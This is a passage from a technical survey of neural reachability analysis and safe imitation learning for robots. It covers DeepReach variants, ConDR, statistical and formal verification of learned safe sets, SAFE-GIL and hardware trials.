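Training also follows a curriculum that starts with horizons near zero and gradually lengthens them, because the solution for a long horizon builds on the solutions for shorter ones. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) tested an extended DeepReach without this curriculum on a quadrotor and a race car. In both cases, no part of the resulting safe set passed the paper's check.

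### Small residuals and large errors

A function can satisfy the equation almost everywhere and still be badly wrong. Suppose a boat moves at 1 m/s towards an endless straight wall and can drift sideways at up to 1 m/s. Let y be its distance to the wall and x its sideways position. Drifting does not help, so the true value is V = y − τ. Now consider

W = y − min(|x|, τ).

At τ = 0, W equals y, as required. Where |x| < τ, the residual is zero because drifting towards the centre line raises W exactly as fast as approaching the wall lowers it. The residual is also zero where |x| > τ. That leaves only the creases between these regions, which a random sample has zero probability of hitting. Yet for a boat on the centre line, 1 m from the wall, with a horizon of 3 seconds, W is +1 while the true value is −2.

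A smooth network would round off the crease on the centre line. If the rounded strip is 2 cm wide in a region 10 m wide, only 0.2% of random samples land in it, so the average residual is about 0.001 even though r falls to −1 there. The false-safe region is much larger and contains every state with |x| < y < 3. From these states, the actions based on W steer the boat to the centre line and then into the wall.

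Jang and Xiao (2026) prove in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* that if a learned function never exceeds l but is too high by b at some state, the negative values of r along its own trajectory from that state add up to at least b in magnitude. On the boat's centre line, they accumulate at 1 per second for 3 seconds, and the total of 3 accounts for the whole error. A single trajectory fills almost none of the state space, so the values of r along it hardly affect an average over that space.

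They also prove that, without disturbances, a Lipschitz function with the right starting values that satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below the true V. Such a function can therefore mislabel unsafe states as safe, but not safe states as unsafe. Trained networks do not reach zero residual, and they overestimate V at some states and underestimate it at others.

An error in V changes a state's label only if it is larger than V's distance from zero. Small overestimates therefore cause false-safe labels only just outside the viability kernel, where V is slightly negative. For the braking car, an overestimate of 0.3 m produces a false-safe label at 8.8 m and 6 m/s, where V = −0.2, but not at State B, where V = −2.25.

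### MPC as an oracle for the network

Feng and colleagues add labels from sampling-based MPC to DeepReach's training:

1. Pick a random state and horizon, add noise to a nominal control sequence to make 100 versions, and simulate each in steps of 0.02 seconds.
2. Take the sequence with the largest minimum clearance as the new nominal sequence, and repeat ten times. MPPI would average the sequences instead.
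3. Store the best clearance as a label for V, and label the later states on the same run with the smallest clearance still ahead of them.
4. Train the network on these labels alone.
5. Lengthen the horizon gradually while training on labels and residual together, with weights that give both equal influence.
6. After every 0.2 seconds of added horizon, generate new labels. Each search now covers only 0.2 seconds and uses the learned V for the time after that.
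7. Fine-tune the network with a penalty 100 times as large where it marks a state safe and the label is negative.

MPC computes values at chosen states, and these serve as examples for a neural network that extends them to the rest of the state space. The network then acts as a second oracle, and its gradient is used to choose actions.

The first labels are cautious, except for what the simulation misses between time steps, because no simulated run can have more clearance than the best possible run. Refined labels may not be cautious if the learned V is too high. The search also has no terminal set, so a positive label means only that the system can stay safe until the horizon ends.

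The table shows the share of the volume that passed a statistical check allowing at most 0.1% unsafe states. For the 40-variable system, it instead shows the share of the true reachable set that the method recovered.

| System | State variables | Residual only | Labels only | Both | Training time for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a thrust gain | 0% | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 h |
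| Race car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 5 h |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 3 h |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 38.2% | not reported | 97.1% | 2.8 h |

In the vertical drone example, the drone must avoid the floor and the ceiling, and a grid gives the true safe volume as 26.2%. Labelling runs from 300 starting states took about a second. The combined method had a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 7.81 for the residual alone and 0.41 for a network fitted to about 10 million labels. Without label refinement, the combined method's error rose to 0.23 and its verified volume fell to 20.0%.

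The drone's greatest upward acceleration is K − 9.8 m/s², where K is its thrust gain and ranges from 0 to 12. If K is below 9.8, the drone eventually hits the floor whatever it does, so no state with K below 9.8 is in the viability kernel. These states still make up more than half of the volume that this test counts as safe, because its horizon is only 1.2 seconds.

For the race car, none of the safe set passed the check when the MPC labels came from 150,000 starting states, but 53% of it passed with 210,000 states and 76% with 300,000. At speeds above 6 m/s, the network's policy stayed safe from 76.9% of starting states, compared with 69.4% for the MPC that labelled its data, and took 2 ms per action instead of 39 ms. The 1-second horizon is less of a problem here because the car, braking at 9.5 m/s², can stop from its top speed of 8 m/s in 0.84 seconds.

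The quadrotor has to avoid a single cylinder, and collisions take up only 3.1% of the state space, so even weak methods get high percentages. The amount of data mattered less than for the car, and the method already reached 89.8% with 5,000 starting states.

In the publisher-subscriber system, one variable influences 39 others, which do not influence each other. The task is to reach a target rather than avoid one. The problem splits into small parts with a known exact solution, so it is easier than a general 40-variable problem. The combined method's mean squared error was 0.0062, compared with 11.27 for the residual alone.

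### Training towards a subsolution

DeepReach penalises residuals of both signs equally. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train instead towards a subsolution, a function that is nowhere above the true V. They write

V_θ = l(x) − τ · softplus(N(x, τ)),

where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. V_θ therefore never exceeds l. The main loss term penalises r wherever it is below a margin ε. On its own, this term would allow the network to mark every state unsafe, so further terms pull the residual back towards the margin or V_θ up towards l.

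The exact solution of this shifted problem provably lies between V − ετ and V, so with ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, it underestimates clearance by at most 0.02. A trained network V_θ only approximates that solution. If r is at least −δ everywhere, the network overestimates V by at most δτ. Accepting only states with V_θ above δT, where T is the longest horizon, therefore removes every false-safe label.

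In a pursuit game with six state variables, ConDR marked 0.06% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.23% for DeepReach, but it marked 0.65% of the safe states as unsafe, compared with DeepReach's 0.32%. As a filter for three vehicles with nine state variables in total, ConDR reduced the collision rate from DeepReach's 12.6% to 4.2%. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the rate fell from 8.1% to 5.2%. These runs began from states that might already have been unsafe, so some of the collisions may have been unavoidable.

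Raising DeepReach's threshold after training partly achieves the same effect. When both methods were adjusted to the same low rate of false-safe labels in the six-variable game, their unsafe regions had almost the same volume. But in a three-variable version, the baselines had to intervene 60 to 80% more often than ConDR to avoid all collisions.

### One network for many obstacle maps

Each network described so far applies to one arrangement of obstacles, and training a new one takes minutes to hours, which is too long to repeat after every scan. Jang and Xiao instead train one network that takes the nearby obstacles as an input.

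Capping the clearance l at a constant c changes V to min(V, c) and leaves its sign the same. An obstacle then matters only if the robot can come within c of it before the horizon ends. For a Dubins car with speed 0.6, a horizon of 1 second and c = 0.2, the network needs only the obstacles within 0.8 of the car. It takes up to six discs as input. If there are more, the program replaces pairs of discs with larger discs that cover them, which can only make the labels more cautious.

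Like ConDR, the method subtracts a positive amount from the clearance and penalises r below a margin. It also rewards the network for marking more volume safe, so the learned set grows towards the true one from inside. A separate search looks for obstacle arrangements with the worst violations and adds them to the training data. This reduced the share of 2 million new arrangements with negative r from 0.22% to 0.08%.

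The test compared the network with six other methods that handle changing obstacles. In the nine settings with at most six discs in reach, the network had no false-safe states or collisions and covered 96.7 to 99.9% of the true safe set. Each of the other methods had false-safe states or collisions in at least one setting. Preparing a new map took 0.03 to 10 ms, compared with 53 to 248 ms for solving on a grid.

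One baseline computes V for each obstacle separately and takes the minimum, which fails for the same reason as a leaking corner. Even with exact values for each disc, its policy collided in 1.3% of runs in dead ends.

Merging discs reduces coverage. With eight discs, the network covered 86% of the safe set. In one cluttered scene, it wrongly labelled 784 grid points as safe, all of which involved merged discs larger than any in training. A check on the input range flags these cases.

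The labels hold for only one second. Extending the horizon to 5 seconds would increase the radius of the window from 0.8 to 3.2 and its area sixteenfold, so many more windows would contain more than six obstacles.

On a quadrotor with ten state variables, the network's policy collided in 0.004 to 0.16% of runs, the lowest rate in every setting. Among dense obstacles, it covered only 79% of a reference safe set. A network can also classify a state correctly and still choose a wrong action there. In the same test, almost all the states that a DeepReach network trained for a large room marked as safe in that room were safe, but its own policy crashed from 13% of them.

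### Training without gradients of V

DeepReach needs accurate gradients of V during training, which are hard to learn where V has creases. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses the discrete-time equation instead. For each component of the control, the program simulates one step with that component at its upper limit and another with it at its lower limit, then keeps the limit that leads to the higher V. It does the same for each component of the disturbance, but keeps the limit that leads to the lower V. A policy network learns to imitate these choices.

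The value network learns from the value V at the next state and from longer runs of the policy. Training proceeds through separate time windows, from short horizons to long ones. When a window is finished, the program freezes that window's network and uses it as the starting condition for the next window.

In a test where a quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate within strict speed limits, the gradient-free method obtained a verified safe set covering 3.65% of the state space. The main baseline, the MPC-labelled method above, obtained no verified safe set. The 3.65% share is small partly because no controller could avoid breaking a limit from most random starting states.

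On an 80-variable version of the publisher-subscriber system, the method had a mean squared error of 0.023, compared with 0.026 for the baseline. This is again a reaching problem that splits into small parts, so the result does not show that the method can compute safe sets for an 80-variable robot among obstacles.

*Contract2Reach*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, also avoids gradients of V in training. It computes each horizon from the previous one with the rule

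V(x, τ) = min{ l(x), (1 − β)V(x, τ − Δt) + β max over u of V(x′, τ) },

where x′ is the state after a short step of length Δs and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). Since β is below 1, each exact update shrinks the remaining error by at least that factor, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. To reduce false-safe labels, the program compares this estimate with one from a simulated run of the learned policy and trains on the lower of the two. Its accuracy was competitive with that of residual-trained networks on systems with up to 40 state variables.

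The choice of training states also matters. Lee and colleagues search between safe and unsafe states from recent runs to find states near V = 0. According to them, Park and Tu instead sample along trajectories to concentrate training on states the system visits.

### Statistical checks

Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation are ways to turn random tests into a probability statement. In the simplest form, a program draws N states at random from the set that the network marks safe, simulates the learned policy from each, and counts the failures k. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of k or fewer failures would be

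Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If this sum is at most β, one can say with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is at most ε.

With 1,000 runs and no failures, the sum for ε = 1% is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so a failure rate of 1% is very unlikely. For ε = 0.1% the sum is 0.37, which is too high to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Ruling it out with β = 0.001 takes 6,905 runs without a failure, and lowering β to 10⁻¹⁶ raises that only to about 36,800. If the learned set fails the test, the program can accept only states with V above a higher threshold.

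Givens and colleagues apply the same formula to the residual instead of simulated runs. With 200,000 samples, ε = 1% and β = 0.001, the formula allows 1,863 samples above the bound, so they set δ to the violation at rank 198,137. They note that their proof requires a bound on the residual everywhere, which this method does not provide. This matters for the boat because only 0.2% of the samples lie in the strip where r is negative, so the estimated δ would be zero and every false-safe label would remain. Simulated runs would reveal the error, because the boat hits the wall from every false-safe state the test draws.

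A statistical check gives little information about any particular pair. If an oracle draws 100,000 states at random from a set with ε = 0.1%, the expected number of false-safe states is at most about 100, and the check does not identify which ones they are.

The bound also does not apply if the oracle samples mainly near the boundary, where errors are more common. In Jang and Xiao's quadrotor test, one baseline's policy collided in 0.11% of runs overall, but in 1.34% of runs that started within half a metre of an obstacle. An oracle that samples mostly from such states needs a separate test on them.

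### Formal verification

Formal verification covers every state in a region. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, fix a policy π and check two conditions for every state with V(x) ≥ 0:

- x is outside the failure set;
- V is also at least zero at the next state under π.

The set is then controlled-invariant and contains no failure states, so following π from any state in it is safe forever. This guarantee is stronger than one from a check over a one-second horizon.

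The networks use piecewise linear activation functions, so a mixed-integer linear program can express the conditions, with a binary variable for each neuron. A solver either finds a state that breaks a condition or proves that none exists. If it finds one, training continues with that state as a counterexample.

Yang and colleagues verified networks for nine tasks with two to six state variables. The final proofs took 0.5 to 312 seconds. The verified sets contained 40% to 96% of the states from which the fixed policy stays safe, as estimated from 100-step runs. The viability kernel can be larger than the set of states from which that policy stays safe.

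Few counterexamples remain late in training, and a local search can miss them. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use random decision trees to divide the state space into boxes and find whole regions where the conditions fail. They train on samples from those regions and call the solver only when they find no more violations.

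Compared with Yang and colleagues' training, this increased coverage from 49% to 70% on a robot arm with six state variables and cut total time from 7,955 to 1,732 seconds. On a cart with a pole, coverage stayed at about 45% because boxes fit the curved boundary poorly, but training was still about four times faster. The approximate search for regions does not weaken the guarantee, which comes from the solver at the end.

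The proof applies to the model that the solver checks. For nonlinear systems, both works replace the dynamics with a neural network, so the guarantee carries over to the original model only if the network matches that model or the conditions include a margin for the difference. The conditions also apply only at the time steps, not between them.

| Check | What it says about one returned pair | How long safety lasts | Most state variables in these works |
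|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test of simulated runs | At most an ε chance of being false-safe, if the state is a random draw from the tested set | To the end of the horizon | 13 for avoiding obstacles, 40 for reaching a target |
| Formal verification | Safe in the verified model, if the action is the fixed policy's | Forever | 6 |

An oracle with a verified set can also return any other action whose next state, in the exact model, lies in the set.

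For larger systems, an oracle can still simulate every pair before returning it and apply the same checks as for a shooting plan. This takes little time when a graphics card processes many states together. Jang and Xiao's network evaluates V and its gradient at 16,384 states in 2 to 4 ms. At that rate, the network evaluations for 50-step runs from all of these states would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, or about 0.01 ms per run.

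## Simulation and hardware trials of controllers trained on generated examples

A controller trained on correct labels can still be unsafe, because training introduces errors. Trials of trained controllers measure the combined effect of the labels and these errors. In some trials, a reachability solver or an MPC program generates the examples, while in others it is used only to select which states an ordinary expert should label.

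### Waypoints from an expert with a reachability map

In *Generating Robust Supervision for Learning-Based Visual Navigation Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Li, Bansal and colleagues (2019) trained a camera-guided robot to navigate buildings it had never seen. Their network takes a camera image, the robot's speed and turn rate, and the goal's position. It returns a waypoint, which is a nearby position and heading to aim for. A planner fits a smooth path to the waypoint, and a feedback controller follows it until the next image arrives.

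The expert that supplied the training waypoints knew the whole map. Its model of the robot has four state variables and a disturbance that stands for the network's future mistakes, of up to 0.05 m/s in position and 0.15 rad/s in heading. Over the 1.5 seconds between the expert's plans, this can push the robot 7.5 cm off course and turn it by 13 degrees. A grid solver computed two values for every state:

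- V_R, the shortest time in which the robot can reach the goal without a collision under the worst disturbance;
- V_C, the longest time for which it can put off a collision under the worst disturbance.

An MPC program then looked for the plan with the smallest total of

V_R + 30(V_max − V_C),

where V_max is the largest value the solver allows for V_C. If the robot can avoid a collision forever, V_C equals V_max and the second term vanishes, so this term penalises only states outside the viability kernel. The program tried a set of waypoints ahead of the robot, discarded those that needed impossible controls, and stored the best one with the camera image.

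Li and colleagues collected 150,000 examples in 3D scans of two buildings and tested the networks in a third. The baseline expert used a simpler cost function based on the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle. They also trained end-to-end networks, which output control commands directly instead of waypoints. The table gives results on 200 simulated tasks, with times for successful runs only.

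| Expert | Network output | Success | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability with disturbance | Waypoint | 63.8% | 21.0 s |
| Distance heuristic | Waypoint | 52.3% | 18.8 s |
| Reachability without disturbance | Waypoint | 49.2% | 16.2 s |
| Reachability with disturbance | Control command | 8.0% | 19.6 s |
| Distance heuristic | Control command | 31.7% | 25.6 s |

Without the disturbance, the reachability expert's examples produced a slightly worse network than the heuristic's did. The expert's paths reached the goal but ran close to the walls, where a small error by the network caused a collision. With the disturbance, the expert kept to the middle of narrow openings. The benefit therefore came from planning for the learner's errors, not from reachability alone. It was largest on the 242 hardest tasks of a separate set of 500, where the path came within 20 cm of an obstacle.

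The ranking reversed for end-to-end networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the reachability expert's commands vary in subtler ways and are harder to learn. The end-to-end network trained by the reachability expert had less than a quarter of the jerk of the one trained by the heuristic, so jerky driving does not explain the reversal.

Two other explanations are plausible. First, the modelled disturbance acts on position and heading, which suits errors in a waypoint, but an end-to-end network also makes errors in acceleration, which the expert did not account for. Second, the reachability expert drives through gaps that the heuristic expert avoids because it pads obstacles. An end-to-end network that copies the reachability expert will enter those gaps with no planner or feedback controller to correct its errors. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that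 labels that suit one kind of learner can be poor for another.

Even the best network failed on over a third of the tasks. It has no memory of earlier images, so it performs poorly when the robot has to turn back. Success rose with more frequent waypoints up to four per second, then dropped sharply above that rate.

Toufighi, Bui and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Boundary Learning For Safe Vision-based Navigation via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, used the same type of robot and a similar solver to label waypoints as safe or unsafe. Their program simulates the path to each waypoint and labels the waypoint safe only if the value function stays above a small margin along the whole path. A waypoint that is itself safe is therefore labeled unsafe if the path to it crosses an unsafe region. A network trained on 175,000 examples learned the boundary between safe and unsafe waypoints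 from a camera image and the current speed.

The classifier was 85.7% accurate in simulation. It labelled 8.8% of the unsafe waypoints as safe. A simpler classifier missed 6.2%, but did not give an explicit boundary that a human operator could inspect. The solver that made the labels knew the map and accounted for the worst disturbance, so most of the false-safe errors probably come from the learner and from information missing from a single image.

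### Pushing the expert towards danger

One way to get examples near the edge of the viability kernel is to disturb the expert during data collection and record how it recovers. Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-GIL*, use reachability to find the most dangerous disturbance at each state:

1. Before data collection, compute a value function for a system in which a disturbance of up to D is added to the control.
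2. At each time step, draw D at random between zero and a chosen maximum.
3. Find the disturbance within that bound that lowers the value function fastest.
4. Store the state with the action that the expert chooses there.
5. Apply the expert's action plus the disturbance, and repeat from step 2.

Behaviour cloning then fits a network to the stored pairs. The disturbance affects which states appear in the data, but the labels are the expert's own actions.

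Suppose a careful driver in the braking car is 18 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s and braking at 1 m/s². If a disturbance of +1 m/s² cancels the braking for 1.33 seconds, the car reaches State A, 10 m from the wall and still moving at 6 m/s. An attentive driver then brakes at 1.8 m/s² or harder. This recovery goes into the dataset.

The solver does not check the stored actions, so SAFE-GIL is not a safety oracle in the sense of Lutkus and colleagues. If the disturbance pushes the car past the edge of the kernel or the expert reacts badly, the dataset contains an action followed by a crash.

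Ciftci and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a ground robot with three state variables drives at constant speed to a goal among obstacles. The expert was an MPC that penalised collisions. The value function took about 17 seconds to compute on a grid with 101 points per axis. They trained ten networks per setting and ran each from 100 random starts. In the other task, an aircraft taxis along a runway using a camera on its wing. The expert was a simple feedback controller that was given the aircraft's exact position. They ran five networks per setting from 16 starts each.

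| Task | Largest disturbance, as a share of the control limit | Failure rate | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot | 20% | 0.19 | 2,975 |
| Ground robot | 40% | 0.11 | 3,089 |
| Ground robot | 60% | 0.07 | 3,156 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 10% | 0.66 | 9.5 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 30% | 0.63 | 12.6 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 50% | 0.11 | 14.1 |

The robot fails if it collides, and the aircraft fails if it leaves the runway. The robot's cost is the same cost its expert minimises, and the aircraft's is its mean squared distance from the centreline, in square metres.

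Tripling the disturbance cut the robot's collisions by almost two thirds and raised its task cost by 6%. Part of that rise may come from Ciftci and colleagues averaging the cost over safe runs only. A policy that avoids collisions from more of the difficult starts adds more long detours to that average.

Choosing the bound is difficult. Ciftci and colleagues recommend setting it to 20 to 30% of the control limit for the best balance between safety and performance, but at 30% the aircraft still left the runway in 63% of runs. A bound that is too large pushes the expert into states it cannot recover from.

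Random disturbances did not reduce the ground robot's collisions, whether they were Gaussian noise, uniform noise or noise from DART, an older method that matches the noise to the learner's measured errors. Random pushes partly cancel out and seldom point at an obstacle for long, whereas the reachability-based disturbance pushes the robot towards danger at every step.

Ciftci and colleagues also compared SAFE-GIL with a cloned policy plus a safety filter on the taxiing task. When given the aircraft's true position, the filter kept the aircraft on the runway but did not bring it back to the centreline. When the filter used a position estimated from the camera image, it intervened too late. Even with 10,000 extra images to train the estimator, the filtered policy was only slightly safer than the unfiltered one. After training, the SAFE-GIL policy needs no value function or position estimate.

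### Sampling instead of a grid

SAFE-GIL with a grid works only for systems with few state variables and needs a separate solution for each map. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) presents a version called MPC-SafeGIL, which replaces the grid with MPPI, the random shooting method, and needs only a simulator.

Qiu and colleagues turn the game between control and disturbance into an ordinary optimisation. If both act through the same input, with limits U and D, the control can do as well against the worst disturbance as it could alone with a limit of U − D. For the braking car with U = 2 and D = 0.5, this means the car can brake at 1.5 m/s², and the safe region is v²/3 ≤ d, the same as in the full game. MPPI searches for the safest control of this weaker system, and the program applies a disturbance in the opposite direction.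 They prove the equivalence for dynamics that are linear in the control, using a first-order approximation, and use the method as a heuristic elsewhere.

As a check, they compared the disturbances with those from a grid solution for a car with three state variables. Over 100,000 random states, the mean squared error was 0.19, which they describe as low. The disturbance is always +0.5 or −0.5 rad/s, so a wrong direction gives a squared error of 1. The two methods therefore disagreed on the direction in 19% of states if the error was measured in these units, or about 5% if the disturbances were first scaled to +1 and −1. Some disagreement is harmless, because near a crease in the value function both directions are almost equally dangerous.

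The simulated four-legged robot has far too many state variables for a grid. Its policy receives 92 numbers from a laser scanner and the robot's own sensors, and sends speed and turn commands to a separate walking controller. The expert was an MPC with a three-variable model, while the search for disturbances used the full simulator. Qiu and colleagues trained ten networks per setting on random obstacle layouts and ran each network 20 times in a new layout. The collision rate was 37% with a disturbance bound of 30%, 34% with a bound of 50%, and 19% with a bound of 70%. Gaussian and uniform noise again did not help, while DART helped somewhat.

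They also compared it with generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy to produce behavior that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's. With fewer than 60 demonstrations, the adversarial method had a similar collision rate but reached the goal much less often. Its policies tended to circle obstacles or miss the goal. A low collision rate can therefore be misleading without a measure of progress toward the goal.

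The second simulated system was F1Tenth, a small racing car that drives using a laser scanner. The expert steered towards points on a known racing line. DAgger did worse than plain behaviour cloning here because the expert gave aggressive and inconsistent commands when the car was far from that line.

Random noise helped on this task, but less than the directed disturbance. On a track not used in training, the MPC-SafeGIL car covered 68 m on average, compared with 49 m with Gaussian noise, 43 m with uniform noise and 26 m with plain cloning. On the training track, the MPC-SafeGIL car collided less often without a safety filter than the cloned policy did with one. The filter predicted only half a second ahead, so it often could not prevent a collision when the car was already heading for the kerb at high speed.

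### Predicting safety from a map of the surroundings

The trials so far trained networks to choose waypoints or actions. Jang and Xiao's network instead learns the value function, with the robot's surroundings as an input. An MPC or a safety filter can then choose the action.

Derajić, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Maximal Safe Sets Using Hypernetworks for MPC-based Local Trajectory Planning*, split the task between two networks. A large hypernetwork takes a 6 by 6 m map of distances to the nearest obstacle and outputs the roughly 3,600 weights of a small network, which estimates the value from the robot's state. The hypernetwork runs once per scan, in about 2 ms. The optimiser then queries only the small network, which saves time because it makes many queries per plan. One MPC solve took about 5.5 ms with this design and 1.6 seconds with a single large network.

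The oracle was a grid solver. It computed the value function for 20,000 maps, made from 2,500 maps of a simulated warehouse by rotating and flipping them. Training used a squared error with the weight

1 + 1000 exp(−10V²),

so an error on the boundary of the safe set counts about 1,000 times as much as one where V = 1. This reduced misclassification compared with an unweighted error.

The MPC uses the learned set as its terminal set and ordinary distances for the rest of the plan. Derajić and colleagues tested this in the warehouse and in a simulated house that was not in the training data, with 100 runs for each robot model, building and horizon. The success rate was up to 52% higher than that of the better of two MPC baselines, and the gain was largest at short horizons, where the terminal set matters most. As with other learned terminal sets, the usual proof of recursive feasibility does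 not apply. Obstacles may also be hidden from the sensor.

Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, use the same two-network design to produce a control barrier function. They write it as

h = l − r,

where l is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and r is the network's output, which an activation function keeps positive. As with ConDR, h can never exceed l, so the predicted safe set never overlaps an observed obstacle. This does not rule out false-safe labels for states that are still clear of the obstacle. At State B of the braking car (10 m, 7 m/s), the correct r is 12.25, and any prediction below 10 would mark the state as safe.

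The network learns h only for positions near the robot, because a new map arrives before the robot can get far. This restriction cut training time roughly twentyfold. In 100 simulated warehouse runs per setting, an MPC with the CBF filter succeeded more often than the earlier terminal-set method. A simulated quadcopter also succeeded more often than one with a hand-tuned CBF when the obstacles differed in size from those in training.

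Derajić points out that a wrong gradient can also give a filter an incorrect constraint, even where h has the right sign. Suppose a network returns the correct value h = 1 at State A but twice the correct slope with respect to speed. With α = 1, the filter then requires braking at 0.83 m/s² instead of 1.67 m/s².

The map must reach far enough to show an obstacle before a collision becomes unavoidable. For the robots above, 3 m in each direction is enough for most obstacles. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a racing network that takes as input the track boundaries for the next 254 m, the distance the car covers in 5 seconds at top speed.

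### Safe actions as a correction during training

A safety filter can also act on the learner during training, so that the finished network no longer needs it. In *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025) added a penalty to the imitation loss whenever the learner's action led to a state that a classifier labelled unsafe. The classifier was trained on complete runs, with every state from a successful run treated as safe and states from failed runs treated as unsafe unless they lay among known safe ones.

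In a simulated race with camera input, their policy completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while plain imitation never completed more than ten. The policy's laps were 18% slower than the expert's, but only the expert had access to the full state.

Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, train for imitation and safety in separate steps instead of adding the two objectives together. Each training round takes one step towards the expert's actions, then several steps towards safe ones. For every state in a safety step, a filter finds the safe action closest to the network's current output, and the update moves the output towards that action.

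In the racing test, the filter tried 57 actions near the proposed one. It accepted an action if a backup policy, which brakes and steers to the centreline, could then keep the car on the track for the rest of a 15-step prediction. The table gives the share of simulated episodes with a violation and the mean lap time. The learned policies ran without a filter.

| Controller | Violations | Lap time |
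|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 (26%) | 5.171 s |
| Expert with filter | 0 of 120 | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the expert | 55 of 360 (15%) | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 (7%) | 5.189 s |
| Interleaved training | 7 of 720 (1%) | 5.139 s |

The filtered expert never left the track, but networks trained on its actions alone left it in 7% of episodes. Adding the safety loss to the imitation loss as a penalty worked less well than interleaving. The best penalty weight gave 5.8% violations, and larger weights slowed the laps without making them safer.

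Cao and Borrelli prove that interleaved training makes the network safe on its training states if each safety step moves the actions consistently towards the safe set. This condition failed in the race. Only 6 to 7.5% of states needed a correction, and about nine tenths of the resulting change in the network's output occurred at states that needed no correction.

The improvement came mainly from the data. Training used DAgger, so the learner's own driving determined which states the expert labelled. Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on the final dataset from interleaved training with seven safety steps per round. These networks violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 for networks trained on a dataset collected during plain imitation. The same imperfect expert labelled both datasets, so they differed mainly in their states. This supports the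 idea behind SAFE-GIL that the choice of states can matter as much as the labels.

### Runs on real robots

The hardware tests are much smaller than the simulations. The table gives the number of runs without a collision. For Li and colleagues, it gives the number of test sites instead, because they do not report how many attempts they made at each.

| Trial | Robot and test | Baselines | Proposed method |
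|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Turtlebot, three indoor sites | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Ciftci and colleagues | Small quadrotor, five flights in each of four layouts | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Small quadrotor, 12 starting positions | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Derajić and colleagues, terminal set | Delivery robot, one obstacle and four horizons | 1 of 4 and 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Derajić and colleagues, CBF | Ground robot, ten runs with random obstacles | 2, 4 and 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

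In the ground robot trials, the Turtlebot had to pass through doorways and narrow spaces in a university building that was not in the training data. The network trained by the heuristic expert drove into the wall each time, and neither end-to-end network reached the goal. Toufighi and colleagues also tested their network on a Turtlebot, but a person drove the robot while the network drew its boundaries on the camera image. That test has no collision count or accuracy figure.

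For the delivery robot, the baselines failed when the plan was too short. The robot model moves at 0.5 m/s and has a turning radius of 2 m, so a one-second plan covers only half a metre. The learned terminal set compensated for the short plan at every horizon, but each result is a single outcome with one obstacle.

The CBF filter succeeded in all ten hardware runs, compared with two and four successes for the MPC baselines and seven for the earlier terminal-set method. Its advantage over the MPC baselines is clear, but a difference as large as the one from the terminal-set method would arise by chance about one time in five. A simpler network that predicted h directly also succeeded ten times, so the hardware runs show no benefit from writing h as l − r. During the runs, h sometimes dipped slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

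In the SAFE-GIL quadrotor test, a human pilot supplied the demonstrations with a game controller, while a DeepReach network computed the disturbances. Two of the four layouts were new to the policy. The policy had no collisions in 20 flights, but its true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

A filter on the cloned policy also prevented every collision in the simplest layout, but it failed in two of five flights in a harder one. The filter's model assumed that the quadrotor tilts instantly, but the real one responds with a delay. When Ciftci and colleagues simulated the filter without the delay, it kept the quadrotor safe. The same simplified model had been good enough for generating disturbances, because model error at that stage only changes which states the data contain.

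Qiu and colleagues trained their quadrotor policies entirely on simulated demonstrations. In simulation, 73 of 100 runs with MPC-SafeGIL were safe, compared with 41 of 100 with plain cloning. In real flights, the counts were 9 of 12 and 3 of 12, a gap that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The cloned policy often backed away from an obstacle correctly but then kept flying backwards, even when the way ahead was clear. Its training data contained very little backward flight, whereas the disturbances used to generate MPC-SafeGIL's data had forced the expert to retreat and try again. The MPC-SafeGIL policy also flew through a denser scene and past a walking pedestrian, but Qiu and colleagues give no run counts for these tests.

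None of these works reports use in a vehicle, drone or industrial robot in regular service. The delivery robot comes closest because it belongs to the automotive supplier Continental, but its test was a single avoidance task between two points. Both racing studies by Cao and co-workers used only simulation.

### Comparing the oracles on one task

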